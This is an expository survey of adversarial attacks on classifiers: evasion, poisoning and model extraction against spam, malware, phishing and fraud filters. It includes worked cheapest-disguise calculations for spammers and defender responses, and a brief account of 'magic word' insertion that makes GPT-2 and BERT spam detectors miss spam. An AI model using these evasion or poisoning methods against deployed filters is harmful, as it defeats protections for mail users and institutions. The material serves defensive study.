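# Attacks that alter a classifier's input features, and what they assume about the attacker

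## Attacking a classifier through its inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns an item to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters classify emails, antivirus products classify programs, and banks classify card payments. The classifier works from measured properties of the item, such as which words an email contains, which system functions a program calls, or how large a payment is and where it came from. These properties are the item's features, which statisticians call covariates. The item's true label is the class it really belongs to, whatever the classifier outputs.

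Most classifiers get their rule from examples. During training, a learning algorithm takes items with known true labels and fits a rule that reproduces those labels from the features as well as it can. The classifier then applies the rule to new, unlabeled items.

Take a spam filter that scores words. It has one feature per word in its vocabulary, equal to 1 if the word appears in the email and 0 if not, and training is mostly counting. Suppose "watch" turns up ten times as often in spam as in legitimate mail. Its score is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. "Buy", four times as common in spam, scores 1.4. Words typical of legitimate mail score below zero: "meeting", ten times as common there, gets −2.3, and "Thursday", five times as common, gets −1.6. The filter adds up the scores of the words it finds and blocks any email whose total is above zero. (These figures are invented, but early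 statistical spam filters worked roughly like this.)

A spam filter gives an email advertising a watch a total score of 3.7 and blocks it. The spammer leaves the offer unchanged but adds "meeting" and "Thursday" at the bottom. The total falls to −0.2, and the filter lets the email through.

### Why training gives no protection

The designer of this filter had a decent reason to trust it. Learning algorithms choose the rule that makes the fewest or least serious errors on the training data, which is sensible as long as later data come from the same probability distribution. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call this the stationarity assumption in *The security of machine learning*. Under this assumption, the designer can use errors on the training set to estimate errors on future mail.

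Let x be the features of an email as the spammer first wrote it, and let y be its true label. Training and testing show that the filter makes few errors on pairs (x, y) from the original distribution. The spammer then replaces x with x' = a(x), where a is his method of altering emails, while y stays the same. The filter now receives x', which follows a different distribution, so its low error rate on the original emails does not guarantee a low error rate on the altered ones.

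Altering a few input features can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach*, trained a classifier to sort programs into trojans, adware, viruses and benign software using 76 yes-or-no features. It was not a strong classifier even without an attack, labelling 69% of unaltered test programs correctly. When they simulated an attacker who altered one feature, accuracy fell to 53%, and with two, three and four altered features it fell to 51%, 45% and 42%. Half the programs in the data were benign, so always answering "benign" would have scored about 50%, which is better than the classifier did once three features were altered.

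Distributions also shift without an attacker, as when people take up new slang or shops sell new products. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift, and a common remedy is to keep retraining on recent data. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) presented the first formal model of the contest between spammer and filter. It explains that methods for drift do not cover attacks, because they let the data change over time but do not let the change be "a function of the classifier itself".

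Slang drifts the same way whichever filter the designer installs, so she can compare two filters fairly on last month's mail. A spammer, however, alters his messages in response to the filter he faces. If she removes "meeting" from the filter's vocabulary, he stops adding that word and adds another that she has left in. Her two candidate filters would therefore receive different streams of future mail, neither of which is in her archive.

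*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes several rounds of attack and defence in the history of image spam. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside attached pictures, where filters that analysed text could not find it. Designers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures to defeat the extraction, and designers responded with classifiers that used low-level visual features.

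### Evasion, poisoning and model theft

The padded watch email is an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters an item's features while the classifier is in use, without changing the training data, so that the classifier mislabels the item. The altered email is an adversarial example, a term that became widespread through work on images.

Poisoning corrupts the data from which the classifier learns. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" While the filter is still collecting training data, he sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words cannot tell the two apart. If the harmless version enters the training set as legitimate mail, the later pitch is more likely to pass. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a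 taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to shift Gmail's spam classifier so that other malicious mail would get through.

In model theft, called model extraction in the technical literature, the attacker submits inputs to a classifier and uses the outputs to reconstruct the model or build one that behaves like it. The classifier doesn't need to mislabel anything for this to work. But theft is often a preparation for evasion, since a spammer with a good copy of a filter can test emails on it in private. Researchers got past the security company Proofpoint's email protection system in much this way, by training a model to imitate it and using what they learned to attack the real system.

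Evasion and poisoning are easy to distinguish when a classifier is trained only once. But many deployed filters retrain on the mail they receive, so an email that evades the filter this week may be part of its training data next week. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the attackers in the real poisoning cases they list, including Gmail's, relied on continuous updating.

### Sorting attacks along three axes

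Researchers at Berkeley developed the most influential taxonomy of these attacks. It classifies them by what the attacker can influence, what kind of harm he does, and how specific he is about which items are misclassified. Barreno and colleagues published a first version in 2006 and expanded it in 2010. Huang, Joseph and colleagues restated it with one addition in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011).

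An attack's influence is causative if it works through the training data, as the rearranged watch pitch does, and exploratory if it does not affect training, as the padded watch email does.

Attacks also differ in the harm they cause. An integrity attack lets hostile items through as false negatives, as when the watch email reaches the inbox. An availability attack makes the system unusable, usually by causing false positives. Huang and colleagues describe one against SpamBayes, a statistical filter that computes a spam score for each word from its occurrence in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends emails containing a very long list of ordinary words, perhaps every word in a dictionary of the victim's language. After SpamBayes trains on these emails as spam, every word on the list has a higher spam score, and the filter starts to block legitimate mail. A user who keeps losing real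 mail is likely to switch the filter off, which lets the spammer's advertisements through. The 2011 version adds privacy violations, in which the attacker uses the system's responses to infer confidential information.

The last axis runs from targeted to indiscriminate attacks. The dictionary attack is indiscriminate because the attacker doesn't care which emails are blocked. The focused attack targets one legitimate message, such as a competitor's reply to a customer. The attacker guesses words that the message will contain and sends spam full of them, so that SpamBayes learns to associate those words with spam. Huang and colleagues ran 200 focused attacks in which the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word in the target message. They found the attacks highly effective even when attack emails made up a small percentage of the training set.

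Two choices on each of three axes give eight classes. Later writers mostly dropped the Berkeley vocabulary, and the NIST taxonomy of March 2025 organizes the same subject by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The two sets of terms correspond roughly as follows.

| Common name | Barreno and colleagues, Huang and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
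| Evasion | Exploratory integrity attack | Evasion: an integrity violation at the deployment stage |
| Poisoning | Causative attack | Poisoning: an integrity or availability violation at the training stage |
| Model theft | Probing, within exploratory attacks | Model extraction: a privacy compromise |

Biggio and Roli treat "exploratory" and "evasion" as synonyms, but the Berkeley exploratory class is broader. It also includes probing and unusual attacks such as forging a victim's address as the sender of spam so that bounced messages flood the victim's inbox.

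"Targeted" is more confusing because it has two meanings. In the Berkeley taxonomy, an attack is targeted if the attacker cares about particular items. Many papers on images call an attack targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Vassilev and colleagues use the first meaning when they discuss poisoning and the second when they discuss evasion. Only the Berkeley meaning distinguishes between attacks on a spam filter, because a filter with two classes can give each message only one wrong label.

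The NIST document seems mistaken in tracing evasion back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. According to Barreno and colleagues, Kearns and Li studied an attacker who controls a fraction of the training examples, which is poisoning.

### The threat model

A filter may withstand some attacks of a given class but not others. Suppose that no word in the example filter's vocabulary scores lower than "meeting". A spammer who can add only one word then fails, since the watch email still totals 1.4, but one who can add two words succeeds. Whether the filter is secure therefore depends on which spammer the designer has in mind, and a threat model specifies that spammer.

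*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) builds its threat model from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

They define the attacker's goal as making some quantity as large or as small as possible. They point out that just crossing the threshold is a poor goal, because the designer can undo it with a slight adjustment. The padded watch email scores −0.2, so a designer who starts to block everything above −0.5 catches it again, but also blocks some legitimate mail. A sensible spammer therefore lowers the score as far as he can.

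The attacker may know the training data, the features, the type of learning algorithm and the trained model itself (here, the list of word scores). The attacker may also have feedback, meaning the labels that the classifier gives to items the attacker chooses.

The attacker's capability covers what he can alter and by how much. In evasion, by definition, he cannot alter the training data. Biggio and colleagues also set a maximum distance between the original item and the altered one. For spam, this could be a limit on the number of words changed, small enough that the message keeps its meaning.

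The NIST taxonomy keeps all three parts but moves one item. Vassilev and colleagues count the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs, which they call query access, as a capability, while Biggio and colleagues list the resulting feedback under knowledge. Anyone comparing two threat models should look for it under both categories.

### What the standard description assumes

Gallego and colleagues describe the usual model of classification in security, in which an attacker tries to deceive the classifier by "manipulating the covariates of instances to obtain a benefit". They consider only exploratory integrity attacks, or evasion. The choice is reasonable. Although Huang and colleagues found poisoning a more compelling subject, they noted that spammers' known attacks on deployed filters tended to be evasion.

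The sentence is short, and a model built on it has to supply a good deal that it leaves unsaid:

- The attacker gains something from the wrong label, and the gain has a size that he can weigh against his costs. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues he leaves an email alone when altering it would cost more than fooling the filter is worth.
- His powers have limits. If he could change every feature freely at no cost, he could give his spam the exact features of a legitimate email, and no classifier that relied on those features could separate the two.
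- The true label survives the alteration. A watch advertisement with "meeting" at the bottom is still an advertisement. If the spammer deletes the offer as well, the filter is right to let the email through, and nobody has fooled it.
- He knows something about the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues let him know everything, down to the probabilities behind each word's score. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the classifier an unrealistic assumption.
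- The two sides move in some order. In the Berkeley papers the defender picks a learning algorithm and the attacker then picks his method, possibly knowing her choice. Other orders are possible, and they can lead to different best strategies.
- Each side knows what the other wants. Dalvi and colleagues adopt this as the standard assumption of game theory while granting that it is unlikely to hold in practice. Gallego and colleagues reject it for security, where adversaries try to conceal such information.

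## The first formal model: a spammer and a spam filter

In a 2004 paper, Dalvi and four colleagues at the University of Washington modeled spam filtering as a game between a filter designer, who wants to block spam without blocking legitimate mail, and a spammer, who can alter his emails but incurs a penalty for doing so. They worked out one move for each player. The spammer finds the changes that get past an ordinary filter with the smallest penalty, and the designer then builds a filter that accounts for those changes.

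### What each side gains and pays

The designer assigns a utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is, to each combination of the filter's verdict and the email's true label. In the paper's experiments, the utility is 1 for each email classified correctly, −1 for each spam email let through, and −10, −100 or −1,000 for each legitimate email blocked, depending on the run.

The spammer gets a payoff of 20 for each spam email that reaches an inbox and 0 for anything else. The game is not zero-sum, because blocking a legitimate email is the worst outcome for the defender but makes no difference to the spammer.

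Altering an email from x to x' costs the spammer W(x, x'), the sum of the costs of the individual feature changes. W is in the same unit as his gains, so he can subtract it from them. It includes costs other than money spent, such as sales lost when a change makes the advertisement less persuasive.

In the model, the designer may also have to pay to measure a feature. The experiments don't test this part, because checking an email for a word costs almost nothing. Dalvi and colleagues had counter-terrorism in mind, where a single measurement can require many people and expensive equipment.

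Each player maximizes an average over all emails, weighted by how often each email occurs:

- Designer: utility of the verdict on a(x), given the true label, minus measurement costs.
- Spammer: utility of the verdict on a(x), given the true label, minus W(x, a(x)).

Here a(x) is the email after the spammer has dealt with it. Legitimate senders alter nothing, so for their mail a(x) = x.

The spammer's best strategy is to leave an email alone if the filter would already pass it. If the filter would block it, he finds the lowest-cost set of changes that would get it through. He makes those changes if they cost less than he gains by getting the email through, which is 20 in the experiments. Otherwise he sends the email unchanged.

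### Scoring an email by its log-odds

To find the changes that take the least effort, the spammer needs to know how the filter scores an email. Dalvi and colleagues chose a naive Bayes filter, then the standard method for detecting spam. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an email is spam equal the overall ratio of spam to legitimate mail, multiplied by how many times more often its exact combination of features occurs in spam than in legitimate mail.

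The designer cannot estimate that second factor by counting whole emails, since almost every email is unique. Instead, she uses counts of single words to estimate their probabilities and multiplies these together, as if words occurred independently within each class of mail. Some words do tend to occur together, such as "mailing" and "list", but Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues (2000) noted in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* that many studies had found the method surprisingly effective.

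Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

score(x) = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

The sum runs over the words in the vocabulary, and xᵢ is 1 if word i is in the email and 0 otherwise. The score is the log-odds that the email is spam. The filter that blocked the watch advertisement worked almost the same way, but it ignored absent words, which naive Bayes counts. Suppose "agenda" appears in 50% of legitimate emails and 18% of spam. Its presence contributes ln(0.18/0.50), about −1.0, and its absence contributes ln(0.82/0.50), about 0.5. A spammer who adds the word to an email therefore lowers its score by about 1.5.

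The designer also needs a threshold. Her expected utility is higher if she blocks an email whenever the odds of spam exceed

[U(pass, legitimate) − U(block, legitimate)] / [U(block, spam) − U(pass, spam)]

The numerator is what she loses by blocking a legitimate email, and the denominator is what she loses by letting spam through. If she loses the same amount from both mistakes, the ratio is 1 and the threshold on the log scale is 0. With the penalty of 10 for a blocked legitimate email, the ratio is (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5, so she blocks an email only if the probability that it is spam is above about 85%. With a penalty of 1,000, that probability must be above 99.8%.

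The size of the penalty should depend on what the filter does with blocked mail. Androutsopoulos and colleagues treat blocking a legitimate email as 999 times as bad as missing a spam if the filter deletes what it blocks. They use a factor of 9 if the filter returns the email and asks the sender to try a private address, and a factor of 1 if it only flags the email and leaves it in the mailbox.

### The cheapest disguise

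Take a filter for which spam and legitimate mail are equally common and both mistakes equally bad, so that the threshold is 0. A spam email scores 2.5. The spammer can add three words. "Agenda" lowers the score by 1.5 and costs him 1, "thesis" lowers it by 1.2 and costs 1, and "linguistics" lowers it by 2.6 and costs 3. (The numbers are invented.) He has eight options:

| Words added | Cost | Score |
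|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5 |
| "thesis" | 1 | 1.3 |
| "agenda" | 1 | 1.0 |
| "agenda", "thesis" | 2 | −0.2 |
| "linguistics" | 3 | −0.1 |
| "thesis", "linguistics" | 4 | −1.3 |
| "agenda", "linguistics" | 4 | −1.6 |
| All three | 5 | −2.8 |

The spammer's lowest-cost way to get a score below zero is to add "agenda" and "thesis", at a cost of 2. A delivered email is worth 20 to him, so he adds them. If it were worth only 1.5, he would send the email unaltered.

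Dalvi and colleagues write the general problem as an integer program, an optimization problem in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. Let δᵢ be 1 if the spammer changes word i and 0 if he doesn't, let Wᵢ be the cost of the change, and let Δᵢ be the amount by which it lowers the score. He wants to

minimize Σ Wᵢδᵢ, subject to Σ Δᵢδᵢ ≥ gap(x)

where gap(x) is the distance by which the email exceeds the threshold, here 2.5. When a feature can take more than two values, as when a word has several synonyms, each possible new value gets its own δ and he may set at most one of them to 1.

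Three words give eight combinations, but 500 words give about 10¹⁵⁰, too many to check one by one. The spammer could instead add words in order of score reduction per unit of cost until the email passes. This shortcut finds the lowest total cost if all words cost the same, but it can miss it if costs differ. Suppose the email had scored 2.8. The spammer would add "agenda" and "thesis" first, fall 0.1 short, and then have to add "linguistics", for a total cost of 5. "Agenda" and "linguistics" alone would have been enough, at a cost of 4. The problem is related to the knapsack problem, packing the most valuable load under a weight limit, and it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case exactly in reasonable time.

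Dynamic programming gets around this by rounding. Measure scores in steps of 0.1, so that the spammer has to remove 25 steps and the three words remove 15, 12 and 26. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of removing w steps using only the first i words. He either leaves out word i, in which case the earlier words must remove all w steps, or adds it, pays for it, and leaves the rest to the earlier words:

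F(i, w) = the smaller of F(i − 1, w) and Wᵢ + F(i − 1, w − Δᵢ)

The cost is zero once w has reached zero or less, and infinite if steps remain but no words do.

The spammer wants to find F(3, 25). Adding "linguistics" removes all 25 steps at a cost of 3. If he leaves it out, he has to compute F(2, 25). Adding "thesis" leaves 13 steps, and adding "agenda" removes those, for a total cost of 2. "Agenda" alone would leave 10 steps. So F(2, 25) is 2, and F(3, 25), the smaller of 2 and 3, is also 2.

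Many combinations of words leave the same number of steps to remove, so the algorithm stores each answer to avoid computing it twice. With 500 words and 25 steps, it stores at most 12,500 answers.

The rounding makes the result approximate. If the spammer worked in whole units and cautiously rounded the gap up to 3 and the words' values down to 1, 1 and 2, he would conclude that "agenda" and "thesis" were not enough and would spend 4. Smaller units bring the answer as close to the true minimum as he likes, but they require more computation.

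The paper also gives a quick test for emails that the spammer can't get past the filter within his budget. If no word lowers the score by more than 1.5 per unit of cost, a spammer who will spend at most 20 can lower it by at most 30, so he doesn't need to run the algorithm on any email that scores more than 30 above the threshold.

The spammer in Dalvi's model stops altering his email once it passes the filter, since a lower score earns him nothing and he doesn't expect the filter's threshold to change. Biggio and colleagues advised attackers to lower the score further, because a designer can move her threshold.

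### How the designer replies

The email with both words added, x', scores −0.2, and the ordinary filter passes it. Suppose emails with these features make up 0.001 of legitimate mail. A score of −0.2 means they are e^−0.2, or 0.82, times as common in spam, so they make up 0.00082 of spam.

But that is their frequency in spam that nobody has altered. A designer who knows about the spammer has to ask how often x' occurs in the spam that reaches her, and some of that began as something else. Dalvi and colleagues add up the probability of every email that the spammer would turn into x':

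P(x' received | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with a(x) = x'

In the example, the spammer would turn three different original emails into x': one with neither word, one with only "thesis", and one with only "agenda". In each case, adding the missing word or words is the lowest-cost disguise. An email that already matches x' also counts as an original, because the spammer would leave it unchanged. If each word appears in half of all legitimate mail, the four versions are equally common there, and the probability of each in unaltered spam is 0.001 multiplied by e to the power of its score.

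| Original email | Score | Probability in legitimate mail | Probability in unaltered spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 2.5 | 0.001 | 0.0122 |
| "thesis" only | 1.3 | 0.001 | 0.0037 |
| "agenda" only | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.0027 |
| Both words (x') | −0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |

The last column adds up to about 0.019. An email with these features is therefore 19 times as likely to come from a spammer as from a legitimate sender, and the new filter blocks it. The corrected score is about 3.0, higher than the email's score of 2.5 before the spammer disguised it.

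The filter also blocks legitimate email with the same features, but it now lets through the email with neither word. The designer expects the spammer to disguise any such spam, because he can do so for 2 and gain 20. She therefore calculates that the probability of received spam having neither word is zero, so any email with neither word must be legitimate.

In principle, the designer would have to check every possible email to find those whose cheapest disguise is x'. The paper avoids this with two observations about a spammer who keeps his costs as low as possible. First, he adds only words he needs to get past the filter. If the designer takes "agenda" out of x', the score rises from −0.2 to 1.3, so he may have added it. If she takes out a word worth only 0.1, the score stays below zero, so he would not have added that word. Second, if the cheapest disguise for an email is to add two words,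 then the cheapest disguise for the same email with one of those words already in it is to add the other. She can therefore start with emails that differ from x' by a single word, check whether x' is their cheapest disguise, and consider larger combinations only of the words that pass.

She can often stop there. In the example, the two single-word originals and x' add up to 0.0072, which is seven times the figure for legitimate mail, so the remaining original cannot change the classification. Dalvi and colleagues report that this partial sum worked well in their experiments.

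### The Ling-Spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested both strategies on two collections of email. The better documented one is Ling-Spam, which Androutsopoulos and colleagues compiled from 2,412 messages to Linguist, a moderated mailing list for linguists, and 481 spam emails that Androutsopoulos had received. Dalvi and colleagues divided Ling-Spam into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

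The simulated spammer had three ways of altering an email. He could add words at a cost of 1 each, or add words at a cost of 0.1 per character. Or he could replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, at a cost of 1 per replacement. A gain of 20 thus allowed him about 20 words, 200 characters or 20 replacements. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate email, the numbers of missed spam emails out of 481 were:

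| What the spammer does | Missed by ordinary naive Bayes | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not reported |
| Adds words, 1 per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, 0.1 per character | 477 | 94 |
| Swaps synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer could add words at a cost of 1 each, the ordinary filter caught no spam and still blocked two legitimate emails. The designer's utility would therefore have been higher with the filter switched off.

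The adversary-aware filter brought the number of missed spam emails back to 93, almost the same as before the attack. At the two higher penalties, it reduced the number from 481 to 123 and 164, compared with 124 and 165 without an attack. This is probably because the remaining misses are emails that looked innocent from the start, so the spammer didn't need to disguise them and the new filter had no disguise to detect.

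Replacing words with synonyms was harder for the spammer to do and harder for the filter to catch. Most words have few synonyms, and the spammer failed to disguise 73 emails. But the new filter missed 164, many more than the 94 that got through without any disguise. Dalvi and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The new filter also blocked fewer legitimate emails than the ordinary one. It blocked none in most runs, and one when the spammer swapped synonyms and the penalty was 10. The example above suggests that this is because the new filter is more likely to let through legitimate emails that look like undisguised spam, since a spammer would have disguised them. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) reports the same effect on another collection, of 4,601 emails. Its filter assigns probabilities to the spammer's choices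 instead of treating them as known. Under attack, this filter did better than ordinary naive Bayes did on unaltered mail, largely because it blocked less legitimate mail, and the paper gives the same explanation.

The improvement depends on spammers disguising their mail. In the simulation, they always did so when the gain exceeded the cost, as the filter assumed. The program that disguised the test emails used the same algorithm, costs and gain of 20 that the new filter used to infer the original emails. The experiment shows that a designer who knows precisely how a spammer alters his mail can undo most of the damage. No actual spammer took part, and the paper reports no single-round test with a spammer whose costs or gains differed from the designer's figures.

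Ling-Spam probably also makes the attack look more effective than it would be on most people's mail. Its legitimate messages come from one academic mailing list, and words that are common on such a list but rare in advertising should disguise spam unusually well. Androutsopoulos and colleagues pointed out that the list is more varied than one might expect, with job postings, software announcements and even some angry replies, but they agreed that it is more topic-specific than most people's mail.

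### Cheap disguises for other classifiers

Adding innocent-looking words later became known as the good word attack. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) lists tests of it against naive Bayes, logistic regression and support vector machines. Other classifiers share naive Bayes's weakness to the attack, and more accurate filters can be more vulnerable.

In *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego (2020) let a simulated spammer add or remove at most two words per email and measured the accuracy of four classifiers on the collection of 4,601 emails, about 39% of which were spam.

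| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered mail | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 89% | 77% |
| Neural network | 91% | 76% |
| Logistic regression | 93% | 68% |
| Random forest | 95% | 66% |

The attack exactly reversed the filters' ranking by accuracy. The random forest went from the most accurate filter to the least accurate, scoring not far above the 61% that a filter would get by letting every message through. In another 2020 paper, the same three researchers and Jason Poulos found that adding a single word raised the share of spam that naive Bayes missed from 19% to 50%.

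Added text can also fool filters built on language models. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) identified 11 "magic words" in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron and inserted such words, or whole sentences, into spam. It tested two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT. The attacks' success varied widely with the method and the injection point, but in the worst case the models flagged none of the spam.

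These tests measure how often an attack succeeds. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) returns to Dalvi's question about the minimum cost of a successful disguise. It uses a collection of 11,055 websites described by 30 features, each with one of three values: typical of phishing (fake sites that steal passwords), neutral, or typical of legitimate sites. The attacker may only move features towards the legitimate value. A change he can make within a day, such as fixing the links on a page, has a cost of 1 or 2. A change that takes weeks, such as building up the site's traffic, has a cost of 4 or 8.

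Their algorithm tries changes in order of increasing total cost until the classifier's output changes. It needs no rounding and no additive score, so it gives exact answers for any classifier on features like these. However, it searches through combinations of changes, so it would be hard to run on a vocabulary of thousands of words. They ran it on 300 phishing sites that all four of their classifiers detected. The classifiers were 93% to 97% accurate on unaltered sites. For each classifier, the median of the lowest cost needed to evade detection was 2, and 82% to 96% of the changes were to just three features.

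Keeping mainly hard-to-fake features helped less than one might hope. Allagan and colleagues trained classifiers on eight features, most of them about a site's infrastructure, and the median cost stayed at 2. One of the eight was the site's security certificate, which a phisher can get for free within a day.

They show that four accurate classifiers of different kinds share the same weakness on this collection. Their broader conclusion, that no classifier can do better unless the designer changes the features or the costs, is too strong. The proof assumes that a given share of the detected sites is one low-cost change away from passing, but that share depends on the classifier. For example, no change would get a site past a classifier that blocks every website, although nobody would want to use one.

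### The five assumptions

Dalvi and colleagues number the assumptions behind their two strategies:

1. Complete information: both sides know each other's utilities and costs, and both know the naive Bayes model that the designer trained, down to the probability of each word.
2. The spammer assumes that the designer is unaware of him, and so that the filter he faces is plain naive Bayes.
3. The designer assumes that the spammer uses his best strategy, the cheapest disguise whenever it pays.
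4. Nobody has tampered with the training data.
5. Every change has a positive cost, and changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it in two stages.

The fourth assumption excludes poisoning and lets the designer use old mail to estimate what undisguised spam looks like. The fifth, which is the easiest to accept, is a technical condition needed to show that partly disguised versions of an email end up with the same final disguise. This shortcut makes the search for originals manageable.

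The first two assumptions are in tension, though they do not strictly contradict each other. The first gives the spammer the designer's numbers and the trained naive Bayes model, and the second concerns how she will use them. But a spammer who has all her numbers, and knows that she has his, can repeat her calculation. In the example, he would find that the email with "agenda" and "thesis" has a corrected score of 3.0 and that the original, with neither word, passes. He would then send the original and avoid the cost of 2. The adversary-aware filter is therefore the best reply only to a spammer who knows everything else about the designer but does not know that she is adjusting the filter in response to him.

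Dalvi and colleagues justify this by the order of events. Designers usually begin with a filter that takes no account of attacks, spammers then work out how to beat it, and the designers respond. In that sequence, the second assumption is true when the spammer chooses his disguise, but it becomes doubtful once the new filter is in use, since he can change his disguise again. Dalvi and colleagues could instead have looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. They state, omitting the proof, that one always exists in a special case, and leave the general question open. In their repeated version of the game, the spammer still assumes that every new filter is naive Bayes.

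*Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* points out that the model uses complete information twice. The spammer needs it to find his cheapest disguise, and the designer needs it to work out which emails the spammer would disguise and how. Dalvi and colleagues think each side can usually make a rough guess at the other's numbers.

How wrong the designer's guess can be before the filter fails depends on the case. Suppose she believes that "agenda" costs the spammer 4 instead of 1. She then expects him to add "linguistics" to an email with neither "agenda" nor "thesis", and to one with only "thesis". In her calculation, only one of the three altered originals, the email with "agenda" alone, still becomes x'. The total falls from 0.019 to 0.0035, which is still more than the 0.001 for legitimate mail, so her filter blocks x'. If she makes the same mistake about "thesis" as well, she no longer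 expects the spammer to disguise any email as x'. The total returns to 0.00082, and the spam gets through.

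## What the person altering the features wants

The spammer in Dalvi's model alters an email only to get it delivered. In other models the attacker has a different aim, and a designer who adopts one of them will train a different classifier. In much of the work on images, the attacker wants whatever hurts the defender most. In work on fraud, the attacker wants a profit. In work on loans and school admissions, the person altering the features is an ordinary applicant who wants to be accepted.

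### An attacker who wants the defender to lose

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained image classifiers to solve this problem:

minimize over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's output gets further from the true label y. The attacker adds a change δ to the features x, and S is the set of permitted changes. Inside the brackets, the attacker picks the change in S that raises the loss the most. The designer picks the parameters that minimize the average of these maximum losses. Researchers call this a minimax objective, and they call training on it adversarial or worst-case training.

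The objective follows from the spammer's model after two substitutions. In general, the attacker picks the altered item x' that maximizes his gain minus his cost:

G(y, f(x')) − W(x, x')

If the attacker's gain G equals the defender's loss L, and changes have zero cost inside S and infinite cost outside it, the attacker stays inside S and maximizes L. The defender minimizes her average loss after the attacker's changes, which gives the formula above. Unlike the spammer's game, this game is zero-sum.

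These substitutions change what the attacker does. Dalvi's spammer stops adding words once the email passes. An attacker allowed to add up to 20 words without penalty adds all 20 if the last one still raises the loss, but never adds a 21st, however much he would gain. He also alters every item, including those that nobody has a reason to disguise.

Suppose the attacker in the watch advertisement example may add up to two words to any email. He can add "meeting" to a spam email that contains "watch" and "buy". He can also add "watch" and "buy" to a legitimate email that contains only "meeting". Both emails now have the same three words, so no filter can classify both correctly, and a designer who trains for the worst case must accept an error on one of them. But spammers don't edit other people's mail, and if she expects only spam to change, she can block the three-word email and lose only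 the few legitimate messages that contained all three words originally.

Finding the most damaging change exactly is usually impractical for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. The program starts at a random point in S, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the loss, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises it. If the resulting change falls outside S, the program brings it back in. It repeats these steps several times, and the classifier then trains on the altered image with its correct label. When the researchers restarted the search from 100,000 random points around a single image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that the method finds attacks about as strong as any that rely on the same kind of information, though they acknowledged that isolated stronger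 attacks could exist.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reports that its best classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, labelled 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks tested. Its larger claim is that a small loss on the worst permitted change guarantees a small loss on every permitted change, so the designer doesn't need to know why anyone would make one.

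Later work also leaves the attacker's aims out of the risk calculation. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025), Campi, Carè and colleagues draw a region around each data point and count a prediction as a failure if any point in the region would defeat it. A designer can try regions of several shapes and sizes to see how the risk grows.

### An attacker who wants a profit

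Suppose a fraudster wants to get two payments past a bank's classifier. One is worth $50 to him and the other $5,000, and a convincing disguise costs $300 for either. He would lose $250 by disguising the small payment and make $4,700 by disguising the large one. A designer who assumes he will spend up to $300 on any payment trains the classifier to withstand both disguises, although a fraudster who is after money would not disguise the small payment. The same budget may be too low for the large payment. If a more elaborate disguise costs $1,000, he still makes $4,000 from it, and the designer has not trained the classifier to withstand it.

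Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, build this difference into the threat model. They work with tabular data, meaning records with columns such as salary, age and type of payment card. Their cost-bounded attacker flips the classifier's decision whenever he can do so within a fixed budget. Their utility-bounded attacker flips it whenever

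g(x) − c(x, x') ≥ τ

where g is his gain, c is the cost of the change, and τ is the smallest profit he would bother with. If the alteration does not affect the gain, this amounts to giving each item its own budget of g(x) − τ. With τ at zero, the fraudster's budgets are $50 and $5,000. With τ at $100, he ignores the small payment and will spend up to $4,900 on the large one.

Kireev and colleagues defend a classifier with a version of worst-case training that measures each change in dollars. The set of changes permitted to the utility-bounded attacker varies in size from item to item.

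The experiments used three datasets: about 3,400 Twitter accounts belonging to people or bots, about 600,000 financial transactions, and about 300,000 home loan applications. Some prices came from darknet markets and others were assumed. In the transaction data, a fraudster pays $0.10 to change the device type, $0.20 to change the email domain and $20 to change the payment card type, and gains the amount of the transaction. In the loan data, changing the hour of the application costs $0.10, a new phone number costs $10, and temporarily transferring a car's ownership costs $100.

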